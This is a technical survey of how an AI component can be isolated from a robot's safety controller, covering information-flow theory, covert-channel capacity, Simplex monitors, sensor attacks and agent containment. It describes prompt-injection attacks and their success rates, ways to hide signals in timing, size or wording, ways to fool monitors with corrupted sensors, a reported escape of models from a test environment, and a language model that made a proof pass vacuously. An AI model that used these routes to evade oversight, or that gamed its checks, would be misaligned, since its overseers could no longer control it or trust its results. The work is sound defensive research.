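Some hidden state lies outside the model even on a single core. Buckley and colleagues exclude the circuits that control main memory, and physical effects such as temperature and power. Because h(u) doesn't include temperature, the AI component can still slow the controller by heating the chip.

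## What can still pass through the authorised channel?

A proof of non-interference shows that the AI component can influence the safety controller only through the permitted route. It doesn't show that a message on that route is true or harmless. Suppose the AI component proposes a speed of 3 while someone stands beside the robot's arm. If 3 is a permitted value, the machine can satisfy every definition above, even one that includes a filter on what the gate forwards. The person's safety then depends on what the gate accepts and why.

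### Endorsement

When the gate forwards a proposal, it performs an endorsement, treating the data as more trustworthy than the source that influenced it. The matching operation for secrecy is declassification, the deliberate release of secret data. Since either operation breaks the basic definition of non-interference, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, prove a weaker guarantee for programs in a small language with security types. If two runs differ only in their untrusted input, and anything on the trusted side differs as a result, at least one run contains an endorsement of untrusted data. Timing aside, a reviewer can therefore find every place where the AI component's data can affect the controller's data by finding every endorsement in such a program.

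Endorsement alone changes the label on the data without checking or changing its value, so a gate that only endorses its input will forward a 7 as a 7.

### Who controls the exception?

An endorsement is more dangerous if the AI component also controls when it happens. Researchers first studied this problem for secrets. In an example from Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, a program releases a secret z if x is true:

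```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can change z controls what it releases. Declassification is robust if the attacker can do neither. An attacker who interferes with the program then learns no more than one who only watches it. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) notes that enforcing this condition strictly rules out endorsement altogether, because endorsed data may influence a later release. A machine with a gate therefore needs a relaxed version, in which the attacker can influence releases only through values the program has explicitly endorsed.

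Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, apply the same idea to integrity. The AI component may choose the value that the gate endorses, but it should have no other influence on trusted data. Suppose it can write to both m and a flag u:

```
x := endorse(m)
if u then x := endorse(m)
```

The type system accepts the first line but rejects the second, because the AI component's flag determines whether the endorsement happens. On the robot, the gate should therefore run on its own schedule, not on request from the AI component. The type system doesn't protect against an AI component that keeps the gate from finishing.

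Cecchetti and colleagues found another way to abuse an endorsement. Suppose the gate must receive an operator's code before the arm may leave slow mode, and the AI component relays the code. Even if the AI component can't read the stored code, it may be able to tell the gate where to find it. The gate then compares the stored code with itself, and the check succeeds. Their example is a password checker that accepts the stored password as the guess. They propose a rule called transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. This rule is the integrity counterpart of robust declassification.

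Transparent endorsement also prevents a cheat in a sealed-bid auction, where Bob submits "Alice's bid plus 1" without seeing Alice's bid. A robot has the same weakness if two planning programs must agree before a fast movement and one can submit a copy of the other's answer. But transparent endorsement only stops a program from copying an answer it cannot read. If the AI component can read the other planner's answer, it can still repeat it, and the usual policy lets the AI component observe everything the controller does. Checks that rely on a code or on independent answers therefore need proof that the AI component cannot read the code or the other answer, as well as the one-way policy.

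These properties are harder to test than non-interference. Cecchetti and colleagues show that refuting one can take four runs instead of two, because it means comparing two attacks, each run with two different secrets.

### What the gate must check

Programs often accept untrusted data only if it passes a test, and Askarov and Myers call this a checked endorsement. For the toy gate it looks like this:

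```
endorse(m) if 0 <= m and m <= limit
    then x := m
    else x := 0
```

The test must depend only on trusted data and the value under test. The type system rejects a program in which the AI component can write to `limit`, because the component could raise the limit to 7 and then propose a 7. A real gate must also copy the proposal into its own memory before testing it. Otherwise the AI component might change the proposal between the test and its use.

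The simplest safe message has a fixed length and fixed fields, each with a short list of permitted values. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which AI agents exchange only structured messages of this kind with the outside world. A simple format also leaves less code in the gate for an attacker to exploit. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026 its models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the software that provided their only permitted network route.

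The range of values the gate permits has to depend on the robot's situation, since a speed that is safe in an empty room may be dangerous near a person. The gate has to determine that situation from sensors that the AI component can't influence.

**Rate.** An AI component can stay within the allowed range and still shake the arm violently by switching the speed between 0 and 3 ten times a second. The gate can limit speed increases to 1 per message but leave decreases unlimited, so that a stop still takes effect at once. The AI component could then repeat the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, so the gate may also need to limit the number of starts per minute.

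**Freshness.** A safe plan can become dangerous if it arrives late. The controller can send a new random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the gate can reject any proposal that doesn't repeat it. This proves that the AI component wrote the message after the request, but a compromised component can still attach the latest nonce to an old plan. A timestamp has the same weakness if the AI component writes it. The gate should therefore measure delays with its own clock and test the plan against the controller's current sensor readings.

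Replaying a message matters more when the message carries someone else's authority. If an operator approves one fast movement, the AI component shouldn't be able to use the same approval twice. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues bind each permission to a particular agent, task and chain of requests.

### AI agents on seL4

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested how much protection comes from restricting which functions an AI agent may call, without checking the contents of each call. Each agent and each tool runs in its own seL4 partition, and an agent can call a function only if it holds a capability for that function. With each call, the kernel gives the tool a number that identifies the caller. The agent can't change this number, so a hijacked agent can't pass itself off as another.

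The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill might read data that contains an instruction to send money elsewhere. Alhindi used the banking and workplace-chat tasks, which give 249 cases with an attack and 37 tasks without one, and ran each three times.

Attacks succeeded in 52% of runs on the ordinary benchmark and in 48% when the agent ran on seL4 with access to every function. Moving the agent to a verified kernel therefore did little by itself. When the agent held capabilities only for the functions its task needed, the attack success rate fell to 7%. The model's instructions still listed every function, and the kernel blocked all 2,095 calls that the model attempted under attack without the required capability.

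The restriction may have made the agents somewhat less useful. Without an attack, they completed 58% of tasks under the restriction and 68% when they had every function, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

For the threat model here, the more relevant test replaced the language model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. With access to every function, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With the restricted set, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%) and 67 succeeded. The 7% figure is therefore low largely because the model failed to carry out some attacks that its permissions allowed.

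In both tests, every attack that got through used only functions that the user's task required. About half of those that succeeded against the model used the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient. The capability allowed the agent to send money but did not limit who received it. To stop these attacks, the gate has to check the recipient, or track where the recipient's name came from, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

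### Replacing a reader with a parser

Alhindi also built a team of five agents that handles a small firm's invoices. One agent reads suppliers' emails, and the others check invoices, approve payments, make payments and coordinate the work. Because the agents pass text to one another, the team combines access to untrusted text, access to private data and the power to change something, even though no single agent has all three.

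Before the system started, a program found these paths by searching a graph of the team's capabilities and shared memory. Some ran through a ledger that had unintentionally become a gate, where one agent wrote notes that others could read.

In the test, an email contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the agent changed the account in 7 of them. The attacker received no money because the team had approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

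Alhindi then replaced the agent that read emails with a small program containing no language model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards everything else. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. The design is stronger evidence for this result than the 40 runs, because it left the note no path to any agent. However, a field that accepts free text could reopen the path, so the supplier's name, for instance, should have to match a list of known suppliers. The program also can't verify that an invoice is honest, so a false total in the correct format still gets through.

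These experiments support the design, but they have several limits. All the agents used one small model, gpt-4o-mini, although the result with the script doesn't depend on the model. The capabilities came from AgentDojo's reference solution for each task, and a designer who didn't know the task in advance would probably grant more. The system ran on an emulated Arm board with a debug build of seL4's MCS version, which seL4's proofs don't cover. This setup also means the tests don't measure the design's speed.

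### How much can the channel carry?

Even a gate that makes every check leaves the AI component some choice, and capacity measures that choice. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the general formula

C = max I(X; Y) / E(T).

Here I(X; Y) is the information that gets through per message and E(T) is the average time per message. The maximum is over all the ways the sender can choose its messages.

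Suppose the toy gate forwards one of its four values ten times a second. Each message carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the capacity is 20 bits per second. That is about 1.7 million bits a day, enough for 216,000 characters of text.

If the AI component can also choose to send nothing, the controller can observe five different things in each slot, and the capacity rises to 10 × log₂ 5, or about 23 bits per second. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) credits Lamport with the observation that silence carries information when the receiver knows a message is due. Silence is also ambiguous because the sender may have failed, as *Silence* (2018) notes. A controller should treat deliberate silence and failure alike. If the gate forwards 0 whenever no fresh proposal has arrived, silence looks the same as a request to stop, and the capacity returns to 20 bits per second.

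Timing can add far more. If the gate forwards each message as soon as it arrives, and the controller can measure arrival times to the nearest millisecond, each of the four values can arrive at 100 different times in a slot. Counting silence, each slot has 401 possibilities.

The rate check reduces the capacity. If the speed may rise by at most 1 per message, an arm that starts at rest can receive (3ⁿ + 1)/2 different sequences of n messages. This number roughly triples with each extra message, so each message carries about log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits in the long run.

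| What the AI component can choose | Bits per second | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|
| Four speeds, rising by at most 1 per message | 15.8 | 1.4 million |
| Four speeds | 20 | 1.7 million |
| Four speeds or silence | 23.2 | 2.0 million |
| Four speeds at any millisecond, or silence | 86.5 | 7.5 million |

### Why bits don't measure harm

The channel's capacity limits how much the AI component can communicate. Limiting capacity helps if the danger is that the component will send a secret to an accomplice, but a single message may be enough to cause an accident. Sending a 3 instead of a 0 uses 2 bits, and a command to release a brake may use only one. Slowing the channel to one message an hour would cut its capacity to almost nothing but still allow a fatal command every hour.

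Moskowitz and Kang argue that capacity can be misleading even about secrets, because it is a long-run average. In their example, the first bit takes 1 unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The capacity is zero, yet the sender can deliver 4 bits perfectly in 15 units. They propose a "small message criterion" based on how many bits can get through, in what time and how accurately, which is relevant to a safety controller because even a single bit may matter.

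The earlier measure δ, the most that the AI component can change the probability of any event, doesn't help here either. It is useful for unintended leaks, but the AI component chooses which permitted message to send, so it can make a message's probability 0 or 1.

*Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2017) proposes counting the unwanted states that an attacker can force the machine into, which is a more relevant measure than capacity. The rate check is more effective by this measure. It reduces capacity by only a fifth, but it cuts the number of possible message sequences in one second from 1,048,576 to 29,525, and the sequences it removes are those with sudden jumps in speed.

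Examining every sequence soon becomes impractical as sequences get longer. The same paper suggests examining one cycle of the machine's normal operation, since industrial machines tend to repeat themselves. This shortcut is unsafe here because a compromised AI component needn't follow the normal cycle. Instead, before forwarding each message, the gate can check that the controller could still stop the arm in time afterwards. If the controller can do so at the start and every accepted message preserves that ability, it is preserved for sequences of any length.

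### Signals inside permitted messages

An AI component can also signal through features of a message that nobody meant to carry information. The controller may react to these features even though it doesn't check for hidden signals. A longer message takes longer to read, for example, and a late one may trigger a timeout. Another compromised program that reads the same messages, perhaps in a log, could also decode the hidden signals.

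Zhao and colleagues list four such signals. Their paper describes a design but reports no measurements, so the remedies below are sensible but untested. The remedy for the presence signal combines their fixed time windows with the default message described above.

| Signal | What the AI component varies | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The gap between messages | Forward messages only at fixed times | A delay of up to one slot |
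| Size | The length of a message | Pad every message to the same length | Wasted space |
| Presence | Whether it sends a message | Forward a default value in every empty slot | The controller can't distinguish silence from a request to stop |
| Wording | The choice among phrases or orders with the same meaning | Use fixed fields in a fixed order | No room for explanations |

The gate has to apply these remedies itself. If the AI component pads its own messages, it can hide information in the padding.

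Wording is the hardest to control because the number of alternatives grows so quickly. A list of eight obstacles can appear in 40,320 orders, enough to carry 15 bits, though the gate can remove this signal by sorting the list. It has no comparable way to standardise a paragraph of English. A sentence with ten words that each have one good synonym can carry 10 bits, and none of the versions looks suspicious. Zhao and colleagues accept that such signals can't be eliminated and aim to keep them slow and easy to monitor.

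Random noise also reduces capacity, but it works poorly for a controller. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database in which one user can signal to another by refusing an update that everyone must approve. With 15 users who each refuse 10% of updates at random, their formulas give a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt, down from 1 without the noise. An update that nobody refuses as a signal then takes nearly five attempts on average. On the robot, such noise would mean randomly rejecting good proposals or, worse, changing them.

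The AI component may still need to explain its plans to a human operator. Its explanations can go to a separate display that the controller never reads, so the authorised channel carries only the few fixed fields the controller needs.

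## How is the separation built in physical machines?

A gate that rejects dangerous proposals may still accept a series of proposals that bring a machine close to an accident, and something then has to take over the controls. In the Simplex architecture, the AI component normally controls the machine, and a monitor switches control to a simpler, verified backup if the machine gets too close to danger. The monitor and the backup form the safety controller.

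The backup doesn't need to be able to do the AI component's job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. On a robot arm, the backup may only be able to brake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that a different, simpler method is better than a second copy of the AI because learned components tend to share design faults, so copies may fail together.

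The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose the arm moves at up to 1 m/s and the brake slows it at 5 m/s². The arm then needs up to 1² / (2 × 5) = 0.1 metres, or 10 cm, to stop. If the monitor checks every 10 ms, the arm can travel another centimetre before the brake acts, so the monitor must switch while the arm is at least 11 cm from a person. At 5 cm, an arm moving at full speed hasn't hit anyone, but the brake can't stop it in time. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) describes confusing states that are still safe with states from which the backup can recover as a common error.

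### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two machines in which a neural network and a safety monitor share one chip under the CLARE hypervisor (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, preprint 2025, journal version 2026). CLARE runs the network and the monitor in separate domains, each with its own processor cores, memory and devices. It also partitions the cache and reserves memory bandwidth. Only the safety domain can drive the motors, so the neural network can move the machine only by sending proposals to that domain.

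The first machine is a pendulum. A motor turns a horizontal arm with a pole hinged at its end, and the controller has to keep the pole upright. The safety domain has one core and the neural network has three. Each message channel holds only the latest message, so a flood of proposals can't form a queue.

The monitor reduces the pendulum's state x (two angles and their speeds) to a single number, xᵀPx. Nesti and colleagues chose the matrix P so that the backup should be able to recover from any state where this number is below 1. The monitor switches to the backup when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the neural network only when it falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. The monitor also checks that new proposals arrive on time.

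The monitor checks the current state, so one bad command could move the pole from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee against this would require predicting the next state. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their tests. Omitting it is reasonable for a neural network that makes occasional mistakes, but not for an AI component that may deliberately choose the worst command.

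The second machine is a wheeled rover that drives down a corridor. The safety domain measures distances with a laser scanner (LiDAR). As the rover approaches an obstacle, the safety domain limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and then stops it until a person allows it to continue.

| Machine | Fault introduced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | A strong push | The backup restored balance and the neural network resumed control |
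| Rover | A constant command to drive at a wall at nearly 3 metres per second | The speed limits stopped the rover in time |
| Rover | A cardboard box thrown in its path | The safety domain ordered a stop within 100 ms |
| Rover | A simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands | The rover slowed near the walls and reached the end without an emergency stop |

On the rover, more than 99% of messages between domains made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less. On the pendulum, the full cycle, including the neural network's calculation, took at most 3.98 ms in 10,000 samples, just under the 4 ms limit. At one sample per cycle, those samples cover only 40 seconds of operation. A late proposal need not cause an accident, because the monitor can switch to the backup.

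Nesti and colleagues built and tested the isolation but did not prove non-interference. The faults they introduced show how the safety domain handles disturbances and bad proposals, but none targets the isolation itself, for example by flooding the memory system or exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. They acknowledge that doubling the speed commands might not be a proper cyber-attack.

The trusted base also differs between the machines. The pendulum's safety domain runs a small real-time operating system, but the rover's runs a reduced version of Ubuntu Linux with ROS 2, a widely used set of robotics software. Nesti and colleagues found that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because its code is complex. A proof about the hypervisor would not verify any of this software.

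### A limit on the probability of an accident

Random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee that a backup controller will recover the system. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that instead limits the probability of breaking a safety rule. The designer chooses the highest acceptable probability for a run of fixed length. A supervisor checks every command from the unverified controller, and a "safety advisor" replaces any command the supervisor rejects.

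The supervisor works in three steps:

1. It checks that a simplified model of the machine would still follow the real machine closely enough if it accepted the command.
2. It estimates the probability of breaking the rule during the run, assuming that it accepts this command and that the advisor takes over afterwards.
3. It accepts the command if the estimate is at most η, and otherwise uses the advisor's command.

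The estimate includes risks from earlier in the run, so the AI component can't use the whole risk allowance again at every step. Zhong and colleagues proved that the probability of breaking the rule stays at or below η whatever commands the unverified controller sends.

The first example was an electric motor, simulated 100,000 times in seven-minute runs with η set to 0.001. A neural network on its own broke the rules in every run. With the supervisor, no run broke them, and the supervisor still accepted about 85% of the network's commands. In the second example, a car's controller chose commands at random while the car followed another. With η set to 0.1, the supervisor accepted only 27% of these commands.

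The guarantee requires an accurate model of the machine and its random disturbances, and correct measurements of the machine's state. Storage is also a problem for large machines. The full model in the car example has only three variables, but its table would take about 149,000 gigabytes. Zhong and colleagues simplified the model to one variable, which reduced the table to 1.55 megabytes.

This theorem complements non-interference by limiting what the AI component can do to the machine, provided the supervisor works correctly. Isolation is still needed to stop the AI component from tampering with the supervisor.

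### The plant is a channel

Control engineers call the physical process being controlled the "plant". The AI component acts on the plant, the plant changes the sensor readings, and the safety controller reads the sensors. Information therefore flows from High to Low through the plant, and no kernel can block this flow. *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* analyses such physical flows using a water tank, and a simplified version of that example shows why strict non-interference must fail.

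The tank starts empty with its inlet valve closed. The AI component's actions, open and close, set the valve. The plant's only action, tick, adds 5 litres if the valve is open. The controller's read action returns the water level.

Suppose the history is open, tick, close. The tank then holds 5 litres, so read returns 5. Under the basic definition, we delete the AI component's actions, which leaves only tick. The valve now never opens, so read returns 0. Because the two results differ, the system has interference even though its software works correctly.

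A controller that satisfies strict non-interference cannot detect that the AI component has overfilled a tank, however good its software is. Two histories can differ only in the AI component's actions, with the tank half full at the end of one and overfilled at the end of the other. Purging removes those actions and makes the histories identical, so strict non-interference requires `read` to return the same value after each.

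The policy therefore has to name the plant P as a permitted intermediary, with the edges AI ⇝ P and P ⇝ C but not AI ⇝ C. The controller may influence both the plant and the AI component. For the history open, tick, close, ipurge keeps open because the later tick could carry its effect to the controller, and deletes close because no tick follows it. The comparison run is open, tick, so read returns 5 in both runs.

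The new policy allows the AI component to change the water level but still protects the record of it. Suppose tick copies the level into a register that the controller reads, and a fault lets the AI component write 0 to that register. After open, tick and this forged write, read returns 0. The forged write has no tick after it, so ipurge deletes it, and read returns 5 in the comparison run. The two results differ, so the fault violates the policy.

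The plant is a poor gate because it doesn't check anything. Physical processes also never stop, so a tick soon follows every action and ipurge keeps nearly all the actions. Something other than the plant therefore has to set the limits. On the CLARE machines, the safety domain does this, because commands reach the motors only through it. The AI component then needs no direct edge to the plant, and it can cause only the sensor readings that result from commands the safety domain accepts.

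The defender can also use this flow. Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues (2016), in *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems*, measure how much an attacker's inputs change the probabilities of the sensor readings, and relate this to how well the best possible detector would perform. If the probabilities don't change at all, the readings can't reveal the attack. A safety monitor therefore depends on this flow, even though the ideal for secrecy is to have none.

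### What if the monitor's readings are wrong?

A Simplex monitor must know the state of the plant to switch at the right time. Al-Eryani considers an attacker who controls both the AI component's commands and some of the measurements. His example is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells. Some measurements come from phones, which an attacker may own, and others come from counters inside the base stations.

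Suppose the water tank has two gauges, the true level is 5, and the attacker makes the first gauge read 0. The monitor can't determine whether the level is 5 and the first gauge is wrong, or the level is 0 and the second gauge is wrong. With a third gauge, the two correct readings form a majority. In general, if the attacker can corrupt q gauges, the tank needs at least 2q + 1 of them.

For more complicated plants, the monitor combines readings over time with a model of how the plant behaves. A plant is "2q-sparse observable" if the monitor could still work out the plant's state after losing any 2q sensors. Al-Eryani proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor to guarantee safety against q corrupted sensors without switching to the backup unnecessarily. The theorem assumes that the measurements are noiseless, that the monitor reacts immediately, and that the AI component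 can move the plant in ways that the remaining sensors would miss.

If the condition fails, the monitor cannot guarantee safety without reducing the AI component's working time. Al-Eryani simulated five monitors under the same attack on a network of six cells, where a load deviation above 1 is unsafe.

| Monitor's rule | When it switched | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one possible state, which the attacker can choose | Never | 52.9 |
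| Use an ordinary best-fit estimate | Step 14 | 0.77 |
| Switch if the possible states disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Switch if any possible state is too close to danger | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| The same, but without allowing for old readings | Step 18 | 18.5 |

The fourth rule is the best choice. The true state is always among the possible ones, so the monitor can't miss a danger, and it interrupts the AI component less often than the third rule does. For the tank with two gauges, the rule means acting on the higher reading. But the attacker can force a switch to the backup at any time by making a dangerous state look possible. The backup must therefore be safe to use at any moment, which is harder for a drone than for a robot arm on a bench.

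With noisy measurements, the fourth rule still guarantees safety if the noise has a known limit v and the monitor allows for it. The monitor can avoid unnecessary switches only if

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀).

Here γ measures how clearly the remaining readings show the plant's state when any 2q sensors are lost. The monitor switches when the deviation reaches τ, and the AI component should be free to work at deviations up to τ₀. In Al-Eryani's example, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.3 and τ₀ is 0.2, so v can be at most about 0.046.

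The most practical result is that adding trusted sensors let the network tolerate more corrupted measurements. With two base-station counters that the attacker couldn't alter, it tolerated one. With three, the counters alone could determine the state, so the attacker could corrupt all six phone measurements without fooling the monitor. A robot designer should therefore connect enough sensors directly to the safety controller, and a proof of isolation can then show that the AI component has no digital route to alter their readings. The rover's safety domain follows this approach by using only its own LiDAR. But Nesti and colleagues did not study sensor faults, and a LiDAR that overestimated the distance to obstacles would defeat the speed limits.

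An attacker can also disturb the plant directly instead of tampering with the sensors. Al-Eryani simulated this with extra phone traffic in one cell. The monitor measured the true load and correctly switched to the backup. The backup kept the network safe with 2 extra sessions per period but failed with 5, because it couldn't correct such a large load. On a robot, the backup likewise needs enough braking power to counteract anything the AI component can make the motors do.

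The exact numbers come from a small, simplified network in which the attacker always corrupts the same sensors, and they are sensitive to modelling errors. When Al-Eryani fitted the model to data with an error of only 0.14%, the standard test gave three as the number of corrupted measurements the network could tolerate, when the true number was one. A designer should therefore require a minimum value of γ that fits the machine's actual noise.

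Readings can mislead a controller even without an attacker. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that a safety check is useless if its model of the surroundings is wrong. Conventional navigation software can check that a drone stays inside a permitted area, but a self-driving car usually needs machine learning to recognise other road users, which is much harder to verify. In a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never determined her path. If a safety controller relies on the AI component's model of the surroundings, that model is another channel from High to Low, and the policy has to include it.

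### Freedom from interference in safety standards

In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, "freedom from interference" means that no failure in one component can cause a failure in another that could violate a safety requirement. This condition is weaker than non-interference and resembles Rushby's safe protection.

Partitioning in avionics likewise aims to keep a failure from spreading. Zhao divides it into spatial partitioning, which stops one component from altering another's code or private data, and temporal partitioning, which stops one component from affecting another's access to shared resources.

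| Event on the machine | Basic non-interference | Freedom from interference |
|---|---|---|
| The AI component takes a file name, so the controller can't create an optional log | Violated | Satisfied, if no safety requirement depends on the log |
| The AI component's memory traffic makes the controller miss a deadline | Satisfied, because the definition has no clock | Violated, if the deadline is a safety requirement |
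| The AI component moves the arm, and the controller reads its new position | Violated | Satisfied, because nothing has failed |

The formal property is therefore stricter about small influences, but its basic form doesn't cover timing. The standards fit the plant more naturally, because a changed sensor reading isn't a failure under them.

Certification standards also call for evidence that differs from a non-interference proof. Zhao reports that the supplements to DO-178C, the aviation software standard, recommend formal methods as a complement to testing. The highest level of the Common Criteria, a security standard, makes formal methods mandatory for the requirements and high-level design. In 2015, Zhao found that most commercial separation kernels were certified under these standards, but only two had reached the highest Common Criteria level.

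Bloomfield and Rushby give a target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing a single system would take about 115,000 years, so certification also relies on a detailed understanding of the design. An analysis of freedom from interference usually starts from a list of faults that engineers consider plausible. But a compromised AI component can choose a combination of actions that no ordinary fault would produce, so a reviewer has to check whether the analysis covers everything the component's interface allows.

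## What do containment designs for AI agents prove?

Several recent designs for AI agents aim for guarantees that hold whatever the AI model does. How much such a guarantee would help a safety controller depends on what the theorem states, whether it concerns single runs or compares pairs of runs, what the trusted base contains, and which channels the model of the system leaves out.

### Any action the interface allows

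Moon and Varshney proved their containment theorem for PocketFlow, a minimal software framework for AI agents. A PocketFlow program is a graph of steps, and the action one step returns determines which step runs next. The policy has three rules:

- The agent reads files only inside one folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes at most a fixed number of steps.

A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on one step, where s is the state before the step, a is the AI's action, e is the resulting outside event, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the framework rejects an action, e is an event with no effect. According to the theorem, Π holds at every step of every run, for any sequence of actions.

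Dafny first checks that a short abstract model obeys the policy, using an invariant that stays true after every possible action. It then checks that each step of a more detailed model corresponds to an abstract step with the same action. Every run of the detailed model therefore has a matching abstract run with the same actions. Because the abstract run obeys the policy and the events in the two runs correspond, the detailed run obeys the policy too.

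The theorem concerns single runs, and it applies to a real machine only if every outside effect passes through the modelled interface. If the agent's process can open a network connection directly, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover that connection. The interface also needs to be narrow, because a policy that permits the action "run any shell command" restricts almost nothing.

A specification can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Moon and Varshney used language models to write specifications and proofs. In one test, the agent read documents from an approved list, but the standard policy template had an entry for tool calls and none for documents. When the language model could see the agent's code, it left the record of tool calls permanently empty. The rule that every recorded call must be on the approved list was then true because there were no recorded calls. Dafny accepted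 the proof and the specification passed three automatic quality checks, although no verified rule covered the documents.

### Rules in front of the motors

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, propose a design for physical machines such as self-driving cars. The AI runs on its own computer and sends commands to a "rule enforcement module" on another, which does the work of both the gate and the safety controller. Only this module can access the motors and sensors. Given a command c, rules r and the state s of the machine, it outputs

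rectify(c, r, s),

which may be the original command, a safer one or no command at all. For example, if the AI asks for a sharper turn than the car's speed allows, the module substitutes the sharpest permitted turn.

People sign the module and its rules with private keys kept in hardware. A trusted platform built around a security chip checks the module's signature before loading it, and the module checks the signature on the rules. The theorem is that for every command and every state, the module's output is acceptable in that state. Like Moon and Varshney's theorem, it does not involve comparing runs.

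Wang and colleagues assume most of this conclusion. They assume that there is a set of rules for which rectify(c, r, s) is always acceptable, and that the module computes rectify correctly. They then prove that the module and rules in use are the ones people signed, which is useful because it stops the AI from substituting its own rules. But they only assume that the rules leave enough room to brake and don't rely on a sensor that an attacker can fool.

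A signature also doesn't show that the signed code is free of bugs. The prototype runs on Linux, and a flaw in Linux might let the AI take control after every signature check has passed. Wang and colleagues argue that the cryptography would withstand even an AI of unlimited intelligence, because its only option would be to try every key. Their argument holds only if no faster method exists, and such an AI would be well placed to find one.

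The separate computers remove many of the routes through shared hardware. However, the formal model has no clock, and the nine attack paths that Wang and colleagues analyse don't include flooding the module with commands.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini planned routes on small grid maps. It succeeded on 90% of 3×3 maps, 70% of 5×5 maps and 10% of 7×7 maps. When the module rejected illegal moves and prompted the model to try again, the model succeeded on all of them. In other tests, an altered module would not load, and other programs could not access the motor controls. These tests show that the module corrects a model's mistakes and resists simple tampering, but none involved a capable attacker.

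### Interference without a forbidden action

Suppose the AI component and the safety controller store records on the same disk, which has room for ten more. A containment policy limits the AI component to ten steps and lets it call a tool named append, which stores one record. The controller's save action stores a record and returns "saved", or returns "full" if there is no room.

If the AI component calls append ten times, the run satisfies the policy because every call is on the approved list and the number of steps is within the limit. But save then returns "full". Purging the AI component's actions leaves an empty history, after which save returns "saved", so the AI component has interfered with the controller without taking a forbidden action.

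Non-interference doesn't imply the containment policy either. An AI component that emails the user's files to a stranger breaks the policy, but it may not change anything the controller observes.

The single-run guarantee is enough when the harm is an event at the interface, such as a payment to an unlisted account. It can also protect a controller if someone lists everything the controller needs. Suppose the controller never needs to save more than five records. If the policy also limits the AI component to five, an ordinary invariant can prove that save succeeds in every run, even though the AI component still affects how much space is free.

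This is Rushby's safe protection, which covers only what the designer listed. A designer who forgot about disk space would not have written the limit, but an attempt to prove non-interference would still have exposed the problem, provided the model included the disk.

### Labels on data

Information-flow control tracks data inside the agent. It usually restricts untrusted text, such as an email, and protects the user's secrets and the agent's actions.

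FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives every message and tool result one label for secrecy and one for trust. Anything derived from several pieces of data gets the most restrictive of their labels. Nobody can tell exactly which part of a prompt shaped a model's answer, so the answer inherits the restrictions of the whole prompt. One untrusted email in the prompt could therefore block most useful actions.

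To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables. The planning model sees only a variable's name, but it can still tell a tool to forward the contents. To learn something about the contents, it can ask a separate model that has no tools and can be restricted to answering yes or no. A policy can then accept the answer, because the untrusted contents have influenced only one bit. Even one bit may be too much for a safety controller.

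Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. The sequence of tool calls from one run has a combined effect, g, on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if two sets of data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public parts. The definition keeps the tool calls fixed, even if the agent would have made different calls with d₂.

For example, an agent might read a secret bank balance and post "hello" in public only if the balance is large. The post contains no secret data, so explicit secrecy holds, but anyone who sees it learns that the balance is large. Non-interference would forbid this, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because it would in effect ban public actions after the agent had read anything secret.

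Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. Attackers' hidden instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policy checks on. However, Costa and colleagues had labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and someone deploying a real agent has no list of future attacks to work from.

The checks also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

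| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

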